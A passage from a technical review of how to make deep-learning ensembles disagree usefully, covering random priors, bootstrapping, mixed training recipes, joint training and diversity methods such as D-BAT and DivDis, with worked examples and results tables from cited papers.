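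Moving all the observations to (1, 1) makes the example one of spurious correlation. The two features could be an animal's shape and its background, which always match in training. With weight decay, every seed and every resample gives the features equal weight, so every member predicts 0 at (1, −1), where the features conflict. Random priors make some members rely more on the shape and others more on the background, and the spread at (1, −1) is √2. But in a deep network, one feature may be much easier to learn than the other, and a random prior may not outweigh that difference.

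### When priors alone fall short

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared three ensembles, first for linear regression in general and then for networks. One used different seeds only, one added priors, and one added both priors and bootstrapping. They proved that seeds alone give no spread when the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. They concede that this is a bit contrived, since the loss of a deep network is not convex.

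Using priors alone squares the correct variance in every direction of the weight space. In the example above, the correct variances are 1/101 and 1, but priors alone give 1/101² and 1. Changing the prior scale multiplies all the variances by a constant, but one constant can correct them all only if the data are equally informative in every direction.

Dwaracherla and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. Let γᵢ be the average signal-to-noise ratio in direction i, that is, how much the plausible values of that weight change the outcome compared with the noise. Let γ̄ be the average over all directions and T the number of observations. If the ensemble's average prediction is correct, then

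expected divergence from the correct posterior ≥ ½ × sum over i of ln[(1 + Tγ̄)/(1 + Tγᵢ)]

The divergence is 0 when the ensemble's distribution of weights matches the posterior exactly. In the two-feature example, γ is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, so the bound is ½[ln(51/101) + ln(51/1)], or about 1.62. The best prior scale, √51 or about 7.1, achieves this bound. Even at this scale, the ensemble is somewhat overconfident at the familiar input, where its spread is 0.071, and its spread of 7.1 at the unseen input is about seven times too large.

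Priors alone can be enough in two cases. If the labels contain almost no noise, there is little for added label noise or resampling to represent. If every direction has the same signal-to-noise ratio, a single prior scale is enough, but the right scale grows with the amount of data.

### Marginal and joint predictions

A marginal prediction gives the probabilities of the labels for one input. A joint prediction gives the probability of a whole combination of labels, for several inputs or for the same input several times. For an ensemble of M members it is

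P(y₁, …, y_τ) = average over members m of p_m(y₁ | x₁) × … × p_m(y_τ | x_τ)

Each member's probabilities are multiplied together before the ensemble averages over members, so the result depends on how the members differ.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) uses joint predictions to distinguish noise from ignorance when both produce a 50–50 marginal prediction. In its example, two people label a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. An ensemble whose members all predict 50–50 assigns 25% to each of the four combinations of labels. An ensemble of two members who are certain of opposite labels assigns 50% to two rabbits, 50% to two ducks and 0% to the labels differing.

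The usual classification loss can score both kinds of prediction. If ten people all say "duck", the marginal loss is 1 bit per label for both ensembles. The joint loss for the ten labels is 10 bits for the ensemble that considers the drawing ambiguous, but only 1 bit for the one whose members are certain and opposed. (If the ten people give different answers, the second ensemble's joint loss is infinite.)

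A joint score reveals such differences only if the labels in a combination are related. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. A predictor that treats every toss as an independent 50–50 event never learns from earlier tosses. But with 1,000 coins, ten random picks include the same coin twice only 4.4% of the time, so its joint score is almost perfect. Tossing one coin ten times exposes this fault, but a predictor that wrongly assumes all coins share one bias then gets the best possible score. The paper's solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and draws all ten test inputs from those two.

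The paper used this score to compare seven methods, including ensembles with and without priors, on ten real datasets. After tuning, no method had a significantly better marginal score than a single network, but the joint scores differed greatly.

This is probably because a marginal score depends only on the average of the members' predictions. Random priors mostly scatter the members around that average. Averaging removes most of the scatter, but a joint score retains it.

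### Results with networks

Dwaracherla and colleagues found the same pattern on the Neural Testbed, a collection of artificial two-label problems whose true probabilities come from random networks. Each ensemble had 100 members, and bootstrapping left out each training example with probability one half. On problems with 100 input features, no ensemble's marginal score was statistically distinguishable from a single network's.

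Seeds alone improved joint scores somewhat over a single network, and priors improved them much more. Bootstrapping added nothing when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem separately. When they used the same settings for all problems, the ensemble with both priors and bootstrapping did best, so bootstrapping made careful tuning less important.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ensembles of 100 convolutional networks trained on 10 to 50,000 images. Priors again improved the joint scores but not the marginal ones, and helped most when there were few images. In ensembles of ten, bootstrapping brought no benefit over well-tuned priors, and leaving out half the images made both scores worse.

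Bootstrapping helped when the noise was uneven. In one set of Testbed problems, the researchers switched 25% of one class's training labels to the other class. The ensemble with both priors and bootstrapping then had better joint scores than the one with priors alone, mainly with a medium amount of data. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, they gave 25% of the images in five classes a random label from the other five. Priors hardly improved on seeds, perhaps because the small random networks that served as priors were ineffective. Adding bootstrapping that left out 10% or 25% of the images clearly improved the joint scores, and the 10% version also improved the marginal score.

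Three quarters of the labels in each affected class were still correct, so the changed labels were noise rather than a systematic mistake. These tests therefore show whether an ensemble detects uneven noise, but not whether its members avoid a wrong answer that most of the labels support.

Seeds matter more in networks than the regression suggests. Jain and Bates found that seeds caused more disagreement than reweighting the data on all four of their tasks. Ranking the test inputs by disagreement between seeds also gave almost the same order whether the networks were trained on the original data or on reweighted versions, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. They suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. That advice would fail at the unseen input (0, 1), where adding seeds provides no information about θ₂ but a few observations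 with a nonzero x₂ would.

The tests by Dwaracherla and colleagues did not involve distribution shift. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* reports joint scores under shift for models trained on hospital records from one group of similar patients and tested on other groups. Ordinary ensembles did well without a shift but much worse under a large one. For ensembles with priors and bootstrapping, a smaller prior scale improved the scores on familiar patients but worsened them on unfamiliar ones. Longer training also improved the scores on familiar patients, but on unfamiliar ones it improved them at first and then worsened them. Ordinary validation data are therefore a poor guide for choosing the prior scale or the length of training.

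The table sets out what each source changes, what the members still have in common, and what the source costs beyond training several networks.

| Source | What varies | What members still share | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Initial weights and order of the data | All the data and the rest of the recipe, including its preference for easy features | None |
| Bootstrapping | How much each example counts | Gaps in the dataset, cues that hold throughout it, and the rest of the recipe | Usually less accurate members; may need a larger ensemble to pay off |
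| Randomized prior functions | A frozen random function added to each member | Whatever wrong answer training gives them all, and outdated answers on familiar inputs | An extra network per member, a prior scale and form to choose, and more false alarms |

### A warning on a single input

For one decision about one input, a user needs only an accurate marginal prediction. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and asking a person, who is always right, carries a loss of 5. If the averaged probability of the best label is p, answering without asking has an expected loss of 100(1 − p), so the system should ask whenever p is below 95%, however widely the members' probabilities scatter around p.

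This is consistent with *Epistemic Neural Networks*, which proves that a small joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions, while decisions based on a predictor with a small marginal loss can be no better than guessing. Its theorems cover decisions whose reward depends on several labels at once. Exploration is similar, since the result of one action affects which action to try next. A hospital that refers scans one at a time whenever the averaged confidence is low should expect little benefit on familiar data from priors or bootstrapping, because they barely changed the marginal scores.

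Disagreement becomes useful when the user has reason to distrust the average, as under distribution shift. Joint scores matter here because they heavily penalize unanimous mistakes. Suppose an image appears ten times in one joint prediction and all ten members give the right label a probability of only 1%. The joint loss is 66 bits. If one member instead gives it 99%, the joint loss falls to 3.5 bits, while the marginal loss falls only from 6.6 bits to 3.2.

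But the same score hardly penalizes a false alarm. If all ten members give the right label 99%, the joint loss is 0.15 bits, and if one of them gives it 1% instead, the loss rises only to 0.30. By this measure, revealing one shared mistake offsets about 400 needless dissents. A person who has to answer a question for every dissent may weigh them differently, so a large improvement in the joint score could still come with more questions than that person can handle.

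Dyadic scores also improve when an ensemble captures how the labels of two different inputs are related, but this doesn't help a user who needs a warning about one of them. To test whether priors or bootstrapping improve such warnings, a developer would have to fix the share of inputs that the system may refer to a person, then count the wrong answers among the rest.

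## Different architectures, hyperparameters and training recipes

Seeds, bootstrapping and random priors leave most of the training recipe unchanged, so every member can still make the mistakes that the recipe causes. Varying the recipe might remove them. On average, two networks from different but equally accurate recipes share errors no more often than two networks from the same recipe. How much less often they do so depends on what the recipes still have in common.

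### How errors separate as recipes diverge

New hyperparameters are the smallest change, because the architecture, objective and data stay the same. A new architecture can change which features are easy to learn. New augmentation changes the training examples. For example, a network trained on randomly recoloured photographs can't rely much on colour. A new training objective changes the task, and a new dataset can change the patterns that the training examples share.

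Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested all of these changes except augmentation, which they did not treat as a separate category. They trained or collected 82 image classifiers and paired them with a ResNet-50 that classified about 76.5% of ImageNet test images correctly. Their main comparison used only partners with 74% to 78% accuracy. They rescaled each network's confidence before combining the outputs.

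Their main measure, error inconsistency (the share of images that only one network gets right), also gives the share that both get wrong:

both wrong = (error rate of A + error rate of B − error inconsistency) / 2

The table shows averages calculated from the figures they list for each partner.

| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Partners | Only one is right | Both are wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
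|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 8.5% | 19.4% | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 9.5% | 19.3% | 77.1% |
| Architecture | 17 | 11.7% | 17.6% | 78.6% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.6% | 17.9% | 78.1% |
| Dataset | 4 | 18.4% | 14.3% | 81.7% |

Independent errors would coincide on only 5% to 6% of images. Cohen's kappa is about 0.76 for a new seed, 0.67 for a new architecture and 0.49 for a new dataset. So changing the recipe reduces the correlation, but most of the reduction comes with a new dataset. Changing the hyperparameters hardly helped. Those pairs were slightly less accurate than the pair with a new seed, probably because many of the new settings made the second model a little worse.

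The categories overlap because larger changes usually include smaller ones. A network with a new objective often has a new architecture and new hyperparameters too, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A vision transformer, which has a very different architecture from a ResNet, had an inconsistency of 14.7% even though it was trained on the same ImageNet images. A smaller transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet had an inconsistency of only 12.5%.

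The two most different partners were ALIGN and a large version of CLIP, at 23.0% and 21.4%. Both learn to match pictures with text, and they classified the test images by comparing them with descriptions of the labels, without training on ImageNet's labels. A smaller CLIP whose last layer was trained on ImageNet reached 16.9%. This suggests that training on the same labels makes networks' errors more alike, although the two CLIP networks also differ in size. Some of the extra inconsistency may come from the test labels, because only a network trained on ImageNet can learn its labellers' habits.

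ALIGN alone classified 75.5% of the images correctly, and ALIGN and the ResNet-50 together classified 83.4% correctly. Compared with two networks trained from different seeds, the pair had more images on which at least one network was right, and it also chose the right answer more often when only one was. Assuming that it kept every answer on which both networks were right and corrected none on which both were wrong, it chose correctly on about 82% of the images that only one network got right, compared with about 61% for two seeds. The researchers attribute this to confidence. A version of CLIP and the ResNet-50 each tended to be the more confident network on the images that only it got right. CLIP did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature, while two seeds showed no such specialization.

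### Searching for a good mixture

Developers usually try many hyperparameter settings before choosing one, and the rejected networks can serve as members. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a procedure for building an ensemble of K members:

1. Train many networks with random hyperparameters.
2. Starting from nothing, repeatedly add the network that most improves the ensemble's score on validation data, until there are K.
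3. Retrain each chosen setting with K different seeds.
4. Repeat the selection on the enlarged collection.

The selection can produce an ordinary deep ensemble if it picks a single setting with different seeds. For their larger networks, the researchers varied the penalties on large weights and the amount of label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence. With four ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100, the selected ensemble reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a deep ensemble, and its disagreement divided by its error rate was 1.32, compared with 1.18. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy gain was smaller, from 93.7% to 94.0%.

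These gains did not clearly extend to unfamiliar inputs. All the ensemble methods had similar average accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Another test measured how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the hyperparameter ensemble wrongly accepted 23.7% of the house numbers, compared with 18.5% for the deep ensemble.

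In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) varied the architecture instead. Their networks repeat a small block of operations, which can take about 10¹⁸ forms. One version of the search trains hundreds of randomly chosen architectures, then selects ensemble members step by step, as above. The other keeps a population of 50 networks. At each step, it selects the ten that work best together, picks one of them at random and changes a single operation or connection. It then trains the result and discards the oldest network in the population. It selects the final ensemble members from all the networks trained during the search.

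The predictions of five random architectures, each trained with 20 seeds, clustered by architecture. Architectures that differed by only one change also clustered together, so a small edit to a network adds little diversity.

Their appendix compares several sources of variation in ensembles of ten. The figures are error rates on clean images and on images with the strongest artificial corruption.

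| What varies | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 8.2% | 43.3% | 28.8% | 68.4% |
| Learning rate and weight penalty | 8.1% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 67.2% |
| Depth and width | 8.0% | 42.1% | 28.8% | 67.9% |
| Whole architecture, random search | 8.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 61.3% |
| Whole architecture, evolution | 7.7% | 34.9% | 28.4% | 60.7% |

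Varying the whole architecture made little difference on clean images but a large difference on corrupted ones. For the tests on corrupted images, however, every ensemble except the one that varied only the random seed was selected using corrupted validation images, though with different kinds of corruption from those in the test. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing robust networks, whether or not they differ from each other. The main experiments include a fairer baseline, a deep ensemble whose single architecture the researchers also chose using corrupted images. Compared with this baseline, random search lowered the error from 41.1% to 38.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.3% to 62.4% on CIFAR-100.

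Mixing architectures does not always reduce error on familiar data. In a smaller search space of 15,625 architectures, a deep ensemble of three networks with the best architecture had an error rate of 7.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.6% to 7.7% for mixed ensembles. On CIFAR-100, the mixed ensembles' error rate was about three percentage points lower. When the CIFAR-10 ensembles were tested on images of house numbers, the mixed ensembles were about as uncertain as the deep ensembles, so varying the architecture did not make new kinds of objects easier to detect.

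### A standard model and a robust one

A developer who suspects a particular weakness can choose a second recipe that avoids it. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined an ordinarily trained model with a "robust" one, which does better under shift but usually worse on familiar data. They made some of the robust models by removing inputs known to be misleading, and others by retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network.

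The method has two steps. First, rescale each model's confidence until its average equals the model's accuracy on familiar validation data. Then average the two models' probabilities. Neither step uses shifted data. Across 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from new regions and drawings in place of photographs, the results were:

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
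| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Both, after rescaling | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Skipping the rescaling lowered accuracy under shift from 74.7% to 73.1%, averaged over these datasets and three harder ones. Weighting the models to maximize accuracy on familiar data lowered it to 72.1%, presumably because the standard model does better on such data. Even with rescaling, the models were not well calibrated under shift, and the standard model could still be more confident but less accurate than the other model.

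In the three harder datasets, a cue that usually goes with the right label in training points to the wrong one in testing. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water and most landbirds over land, and the test concentrates on the exceptions. Suppose the robust model's score favours the right label by 2, the background normally adds 3 in the standard model, and the pair sums the two scores. If the background disappears, the standard model contributes 0 and the sum is still 2, so the pair is right. If the background reverses, the standard model contributes −3 and the sum is −1, so the pair is wrong. Kumar and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that when the cue reverses, the pair's accuracy falls between those of the two models, as it did on all three datasets. Their reported averages imply about 75% for the pair, compared with 61% for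 the standard models and 83% for the robust ones.

The same pair looks much better, however, when disagreement between the models is used as a warning of possible errors. On Waterbirds, the standard model was right on 60.4% of its worst group, while the robust model was right on at least 88.1% of every group. The two must therefore disagree on at least 27.7% of that group, or 70% of the standard model's errors there. Kumar and colleagues did not test the pair for this purpose, and averaging the models' probabilities hides the disagreement.

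### Stronger members or more different ones

Mixing recipes can lower an ensemble's accuracy if the developer has to accept weaker networks to get different ones. In their study of predictive diversity, Abe and colleagues examined this trade-off with 304 separately trained networks, 206 for CIFAR-10 and 98 for ImageNet. They grouped networks with similar performance into 1,477 mixed ensembles, most of them with four networks, and compared these with 25 uniform ensembles, each with a single architecture. They scored all the ensembles by the standard classification loss.

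When the members were equally good on average, mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. The same was true on CINIC-10 and on corrupted ImageNet images. Replacing weak members with strong ones improved the ensemble far more than replacing similar members with different ones. These results don't show that uniform ensembles are better than mixed ones, and the ImageNet evidence on that comparison is weak because it includes only three uniform ensembles.

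The two findings are consistent because an ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus the Jensen gap. In a hypothetical example, four strong, similar networks have an average loss of 0.20 and a gap of 0.02, so the ensemble's loss is 0.18. Four weaker, more varied networks have an average loss of 0.35 and a gap of 0.10, so their ensemble's loss is 0.25, which is higher even though averaging reduces it by five times as much.

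Abe and colleagues found this pattern only in large networks. Among random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, the most diverse performed best. As ResNets got wider or deeper, their ensembles kept improving, but diversity first rose and then fell.

All of this concerns average loss, which reflects the quality of the combined answer over all inputs. A system that refers an input to a person when its members disagree needs them to disagree where the combined answer is wrong. Strong, similar members make fewer errors but may make most of them unanimously. The experiment did not measure unanimous errors, so it doesn't show which ensemble would make fewer of them.

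### How a weaker member can help

Suppose network A labels 90 of 100 scans correctly, and a second network trained with the same recipe gives the same wrong labels on the same ten scans and no others. Network B, trained with a different recipe, is right on only 80. It is right on six of the ten scans that A gets wrong, gives the same wrong labels as A on the other four, and is wrong on 16 that A gets right. When A and B disagree, the combined answer is the more confident network's label. Assume that B is more confident on three of the six scans where only B is right, and on five of the 16 where only B is wrong.

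| Out of 100 scans | Two networks from A's recipe | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Combined answer is right | 90 | 88 |
| Combined answer is wrong | 10 | 12 |
| Errors on which the networks differ | 0 | 8 |
| Errors without warning | 10 | 4 |
| Questions for a person | 0 | 22 |

Adding B lowers accuracy from 90% to 88% but raises the share of errors flagged from none to two thirds. If the person always answers correctly, four errors remain instead of ten. The person has to look at 22 scans, and the combined answer was already right on 14 of them.

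Checking 22 random scans would find only about two of A's ten errors. B's disagreements are a better guide to those errors because B differs from A on 60% of them but on only 18% of A's right answers. If the two rates were equal, checking the scans where the models disagree would be no better than checking the same number at random, however often they disagreed.

Disagreement between two real models can be a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. MPL, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of its time, was right on 90.2% of the images alone and on 89.0% in combination with a ResNet-50. The figures from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues imply that the ResNet-50 was right on about 19% of the images MPL got wrong, and wrong on about 17% of those MPL got right. On these figures, having a person check the images on which the models differed would hardly be better than checking images at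 random. The true result would be somewhat better, because the models would also give different wrong answers to some images, and those cases can't be counted from the figures.

ALIGN was more useful for checking the ResNet-50's predictions than a second ResNet-50 trained from a new seed. ALIGN was right on about 47% of the original ResNet-50's errors and wrong on about 16% of its correct answers. For the new seed, the figures were about 17% and 6%. The different training recipe therefore exposed nearly three times as many errors, but it would also have produced nearly three times as many disagreements to check.

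### What remains while the data are the same

Varying the recipe doesn't help much if the labellers marked every young camel as a cow. A member could disagree with the others about young camels only if its recipe fitted those labels badly. The same labellers would probably have made the same mistake in the validation data, so that member would normally score worse there. The search procedures of Wenzel and colleagues and Zaidi and colleagues add whichever network lowers the validation loss, so they would tend to leave that member out, and the ensemble could lose the disagreement needed to warn of the error.

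Varying the recipe blindly may not diversify an ensemble if a cue holds throughout the data. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, four different architectures all relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. A recipe that hides the digit would produce a member that uses the photograph, but someone would have to suspect the digit before choosing that recipe. Some of the robust models used by Kumar and colleagues depend on similar knowledge of the cue. Others come from giving more weight to training examples in which the cue fails, which is impossible if there are none.

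When the training data lack a whole kind of input, no recipe can supply the missing examples. Models trained with different recipes may still extrapolate differently, and their disagreement would then be a sign that the answer is doubtful, even if every member is wrong. This isn't guaranteed, and varying the hyperparameters or architectures did not help in the tests with house numbers.

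## Training members to disagree

Networks trained with different recipes may rely on different features, but nothing in their training requires it. A developer can add that requirement by making each member's loss depend on what the other members predict. The general form is

training loss = average member loss − β × diversity

At β = 0 the members train separately, as in an ordinary deep ensemble. A positive β rewards diversity and a negative β penalizes it. If the measure of diversity is the Jensen gap (the average member loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction), then at β = 1 only the loss of the averaged prediction remains. Researchers call this joint training because it treats the whole ensemble as one large network.

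### Rewarding disagreement on labelled examples

If two members both give the right label a probability of 0.99, they can become noticeably more diverse only if at least one of them lowers it. The reward makes this cheaper. With the usual classification loss and the Jensen gap, training pulls member i's probability for the right label, pᵢ, upwards with a force proportional to

(1 − β)/pᵢ + β/p̄

where p̄ is the average over members. Suppose one member gives the right label 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, so p̄ is 0.5. The pull on the mistaken member is 100 in separate training but only 2 in joint training, because the other member already keeps the loss of the average low. At β = 1.5 the pull is −47, so training pushes the member further from the right answer. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, proved that for practically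 any loss, the objective has no minimum when β is above 1. Members can lower it forever by making worse predictions.

Abe and colleagues tested both rewards and penalties in the study that also produced the pool of 304 networks. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, on four image datasets using four measures of diversity. Two of the six architectures were small by modern standards.

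| Members | Diversity | Ensembles | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Encouraged | 86 | 73% better |
| Small | Discouraged | 82 | 56% worse, 40% unchanged, 4% better |
| Large | Encouraged | 134 | 61% worse, 29% not significantly different |
| Large | Discouraged | 149 | 74% similar or better |

On ImageNet, ensembles of three ResNet-18s classified 71.5% of images correctly after ordinary training, 71.1% with β = 0.5 and 70.2% with β = 0.9. A mild penalty on diversity gave 71.4%.

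The researchers attribute the difference between small and large networks to large networks already being confident and right on most images. The reward can't target only the images that the ensemble would get wrong, because doing so would require a perfect error detector. As the reward grew, more test images showed high diversity, and an ordinary ensemble would have classified a growing share of them correctly. In a system that asks for help when members disagree, many of the added disagreements would therefore lead to unnecessary questions. The study did not count how many unanimous errors the reward removed.

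Encouraging disagreement did help large networks that predict numbers, which fits this explanation because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. It also did less harm to classifiers trained with a loss that discourages extreme confidence. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) found that when annotators disagree about the labels, whether it is better to reward or penalize diversity depends on how they disagree.

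It is less clear why penalizing diversity does so little harm. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty may imitate the effect of a larger network, whose predictions vary less, but they did not test this.

### Diversity that cancels out

Ensemble members can have a high diversity score without having learned anything different. Suppose two members make identical numerical predictions on every input. Adding 10 to all of one member's predictions and subtracting 10 from the other's raises the variance between them from 0 to 100 and leaves the average unchanged. The shift doesn't affect the joint training loss, which depends only on the average.

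Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion and tested for it on four regression datasets. Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose steeply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. Subtracting each member's constant offset, which doesn't affect the ensemble's prediction, typically removed about half of the diversity at β = 1. Dropping some members at random also increased the ensemble's error much more near β = 1, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled.

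Joint training also made classifier ensembles less accurate with all eight architectures that the researchers trained on ImageNet. Five ResNet-18s reached 62.7% instead of 68.1%, and five SqueezeNets, which are much smaller, reached 42.7% instead of 56.3%. The problem usually appeared only as β approached 1, so Jeffares and colleagues think a weaker reward may still be worth exploring.

Constant offsets widen the spread by a similar amount on every input, so they are useless to a user who relies on the spread to tell which inputs are doubtful.

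### Disagreement only on unlabelled inputs

Disagreement is costly on labelled examples because at least one member has to move away from a known answer. The developer can avoid this cost by asking members to fit the labelled data and to disagree only on unlabelled inputs from elsewhere. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree: Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability*, do this with a method called D-BAT. Members train one after another, and each new member receives a penalty for agreeing with the earlier ones. For two networks and two labels, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

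−log₂[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)]

multiplied by a weight α. Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The bracket is the chance that the networks would name different labels if each drew one at random from its own probabilities.

For example, a training set might contain only red circles with label 1 and blue squares with label 0. The unlabelled inputs are red squares and blue circles, whose colour and shape correspond to different labels.

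1. The developer trains one network in the ordinary way. Colour is easier to learn, so the network gives label 1 a probability of 0.99 for red objects and 0.01 for blue ones.
2. The developer freezes this colour network and trains a new one on the same labelled examples, with the penalty added.
3. If the new network also uses colour, both give a red square label 1 with a probability of 0.99. The bracket is 0.0198 and the penalty is 5.7 bits.
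4. If the new network uses shape, it gives the red square label 0 with a probability of 0.99. The bracket is 0.98 and the penalty is 0.03 bits.

A rule based on colour and one based on shape fit the labelled examples equally well, so the penalty leads the new network to use shape. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for an idealized version of the task. They also acknowledge that the method can fail if an irrelevant detail, such as a different camera, separates the unlabelled images from the labelled ones. The new network can then keep using colour and reverse its answer whenever that detail appears.

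In their experiments, they trained two networks with D-BAT and reported the accuracy of the better one. These are the results when the unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images:

| Test | Ordinary network | Better D-BAT network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matched the label only in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit above a photograph, only the photograph reliable | 50.0% | 73.3% |
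| Cancer tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Everyday objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The gains were large where a misleading cue dominated and small elsewhere. Some shrank when the unlabelled images came from another source. Accuracy was only 58.0% on the digit-and-photograph task when the unlabelled photographs showed other kinds of objects, and 88.8% on cancer tissue when the unlabelled scans came from a different hospital than the test scans.

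D-BAT also reduced confidence on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-model ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data and tested on CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen label a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. D-BAT lowered accuracy on the five training classes from 92% to 91.2%.

### Independent predictions instead of opposite ones

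A network that reverses the colour rule disagrees with the colour network on every input, yet it relies on the same feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore seek statistically independent predictions. Their method, DivDis, minimizes the mutual information between two predictors (the number of bits one prediction reveals about the other) on unlabelled data. It also keeps each predictor's mix of labels close to an expected mix, so that no predictor gives every input the same label. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the predictors differ most, and the developer keeps the predictor that gets the most right.

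On a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird during training, the chosen predictor classified 82.4% of the worst group correctly. An ordinary ensemble of two reached 34.8%, and using the same kind of labels to choose between its members raised this only to 36.0%. The labels helped little there because neither member had learned to recognize the bird reliably.

### Which unlabelled data, and which learner

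Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that D-BAT and DivDis need different unlabelled data. The colour-and-shape task shows why. Four rules fit its labelled examples and differ only on red squares and blue circles. The last two columns give each rule's mutual information with the colour rule, first when the unlabelled data contain only these two inputs and then when all four colour-shape combinations are equally common.

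| Rule | Red square | Blue circle | Conflicting inputs on which it differs from colour | Bits shared, conflicts only | Bits shared, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Only red circles are 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Only blue squares are 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.31 |

If the unlabelled data contain only conflicts, shape is the best rule for D-BAT but among the worst for DivDis, because colour then determines shape exactly. In a similar two-dimensional test, a version of DivDis learned a boundary halfway between the two features. If the data contain all four combinations, shape is the best rule for DivDis, while D-BAT also pushes members to disagree on red circles and blue squares, which contradicts the labels. On the digit-and-photograph task, using the wrong mixture lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and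 tuning α or adding members didn't make up for the loss. A developer may not know the mixture, because measuring it requires knowing which cue is misleading. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) extends the D-BAT objective so that it needs no separate unlabelled set.

The choice of network matters as well. Moving from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to which would work. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With another unlabelled set and the same training data, it reached 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using the ResNet-18.

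Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they increased the number of members from two to five. They also proved that a larger ensemble need not include a member with the right rule. For n inputs with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 rules that agree with each other on at most half the inputs, although none is right on more than half. The table shows an example with n = 2, where if shape is the true rule, the other three are diverse in this sense and none of them beats guessing on the conflicting inputs. Diversity therefore has to be combined with a learner that already favours something close to the right rule.

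### Repulsion and input gradients

Other methods push members apart without directly training them to predict different labels. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) adds a repulsive force between members during training that becomes stronger as they get closer. With infinitely many members, the right form of this force makes the ensemble match the Bayesian posterior. A force based on the distance between weights can separate two members that still compute the same function, like the network with swapped units described earlier. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried a force based on the members' predictions for a batch of training inputs.

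Repulsion between predictions had mixed results. For networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the chance that a random unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a random familiar one rose from 0.958 to 0.971 with repulsion. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, it fell from 0.843 to 0.791. Disagreement became a slightly better detector in that second test, with its score rising from 0.736 to 0.758, but it was still worse than the entropy of an ordinary ensemble.

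A network's input gradient shows how its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a penalty equal to the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' input gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles, as they would be if one network responded only to colour and the other only to shape. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) uses a constraint of this kind to find rules that ordinary training would miss. This method doesn't need unlabelled data, but it has been less successful than D-BAT and DivDis when a cue matches the label in all the training data. Lee, Yao and Finn's implementation reached 33.4% accuracy on the worst group in their Waterbirds test, about the same as an ordinary ensemble.

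### What manufactured disagreement tells a user

If two networks fit all the training labels but disagree about a red square, the labels alone do not determine the answer. The members of an ordinary ensemble might all have used colour, which would have hidden this ambiguity. A person can help choose between the networks by labelling inputs on which they disagree. On the digit-and-photograph task, Lee, Yao and Finn needed the label of only one image to find the better predictor.

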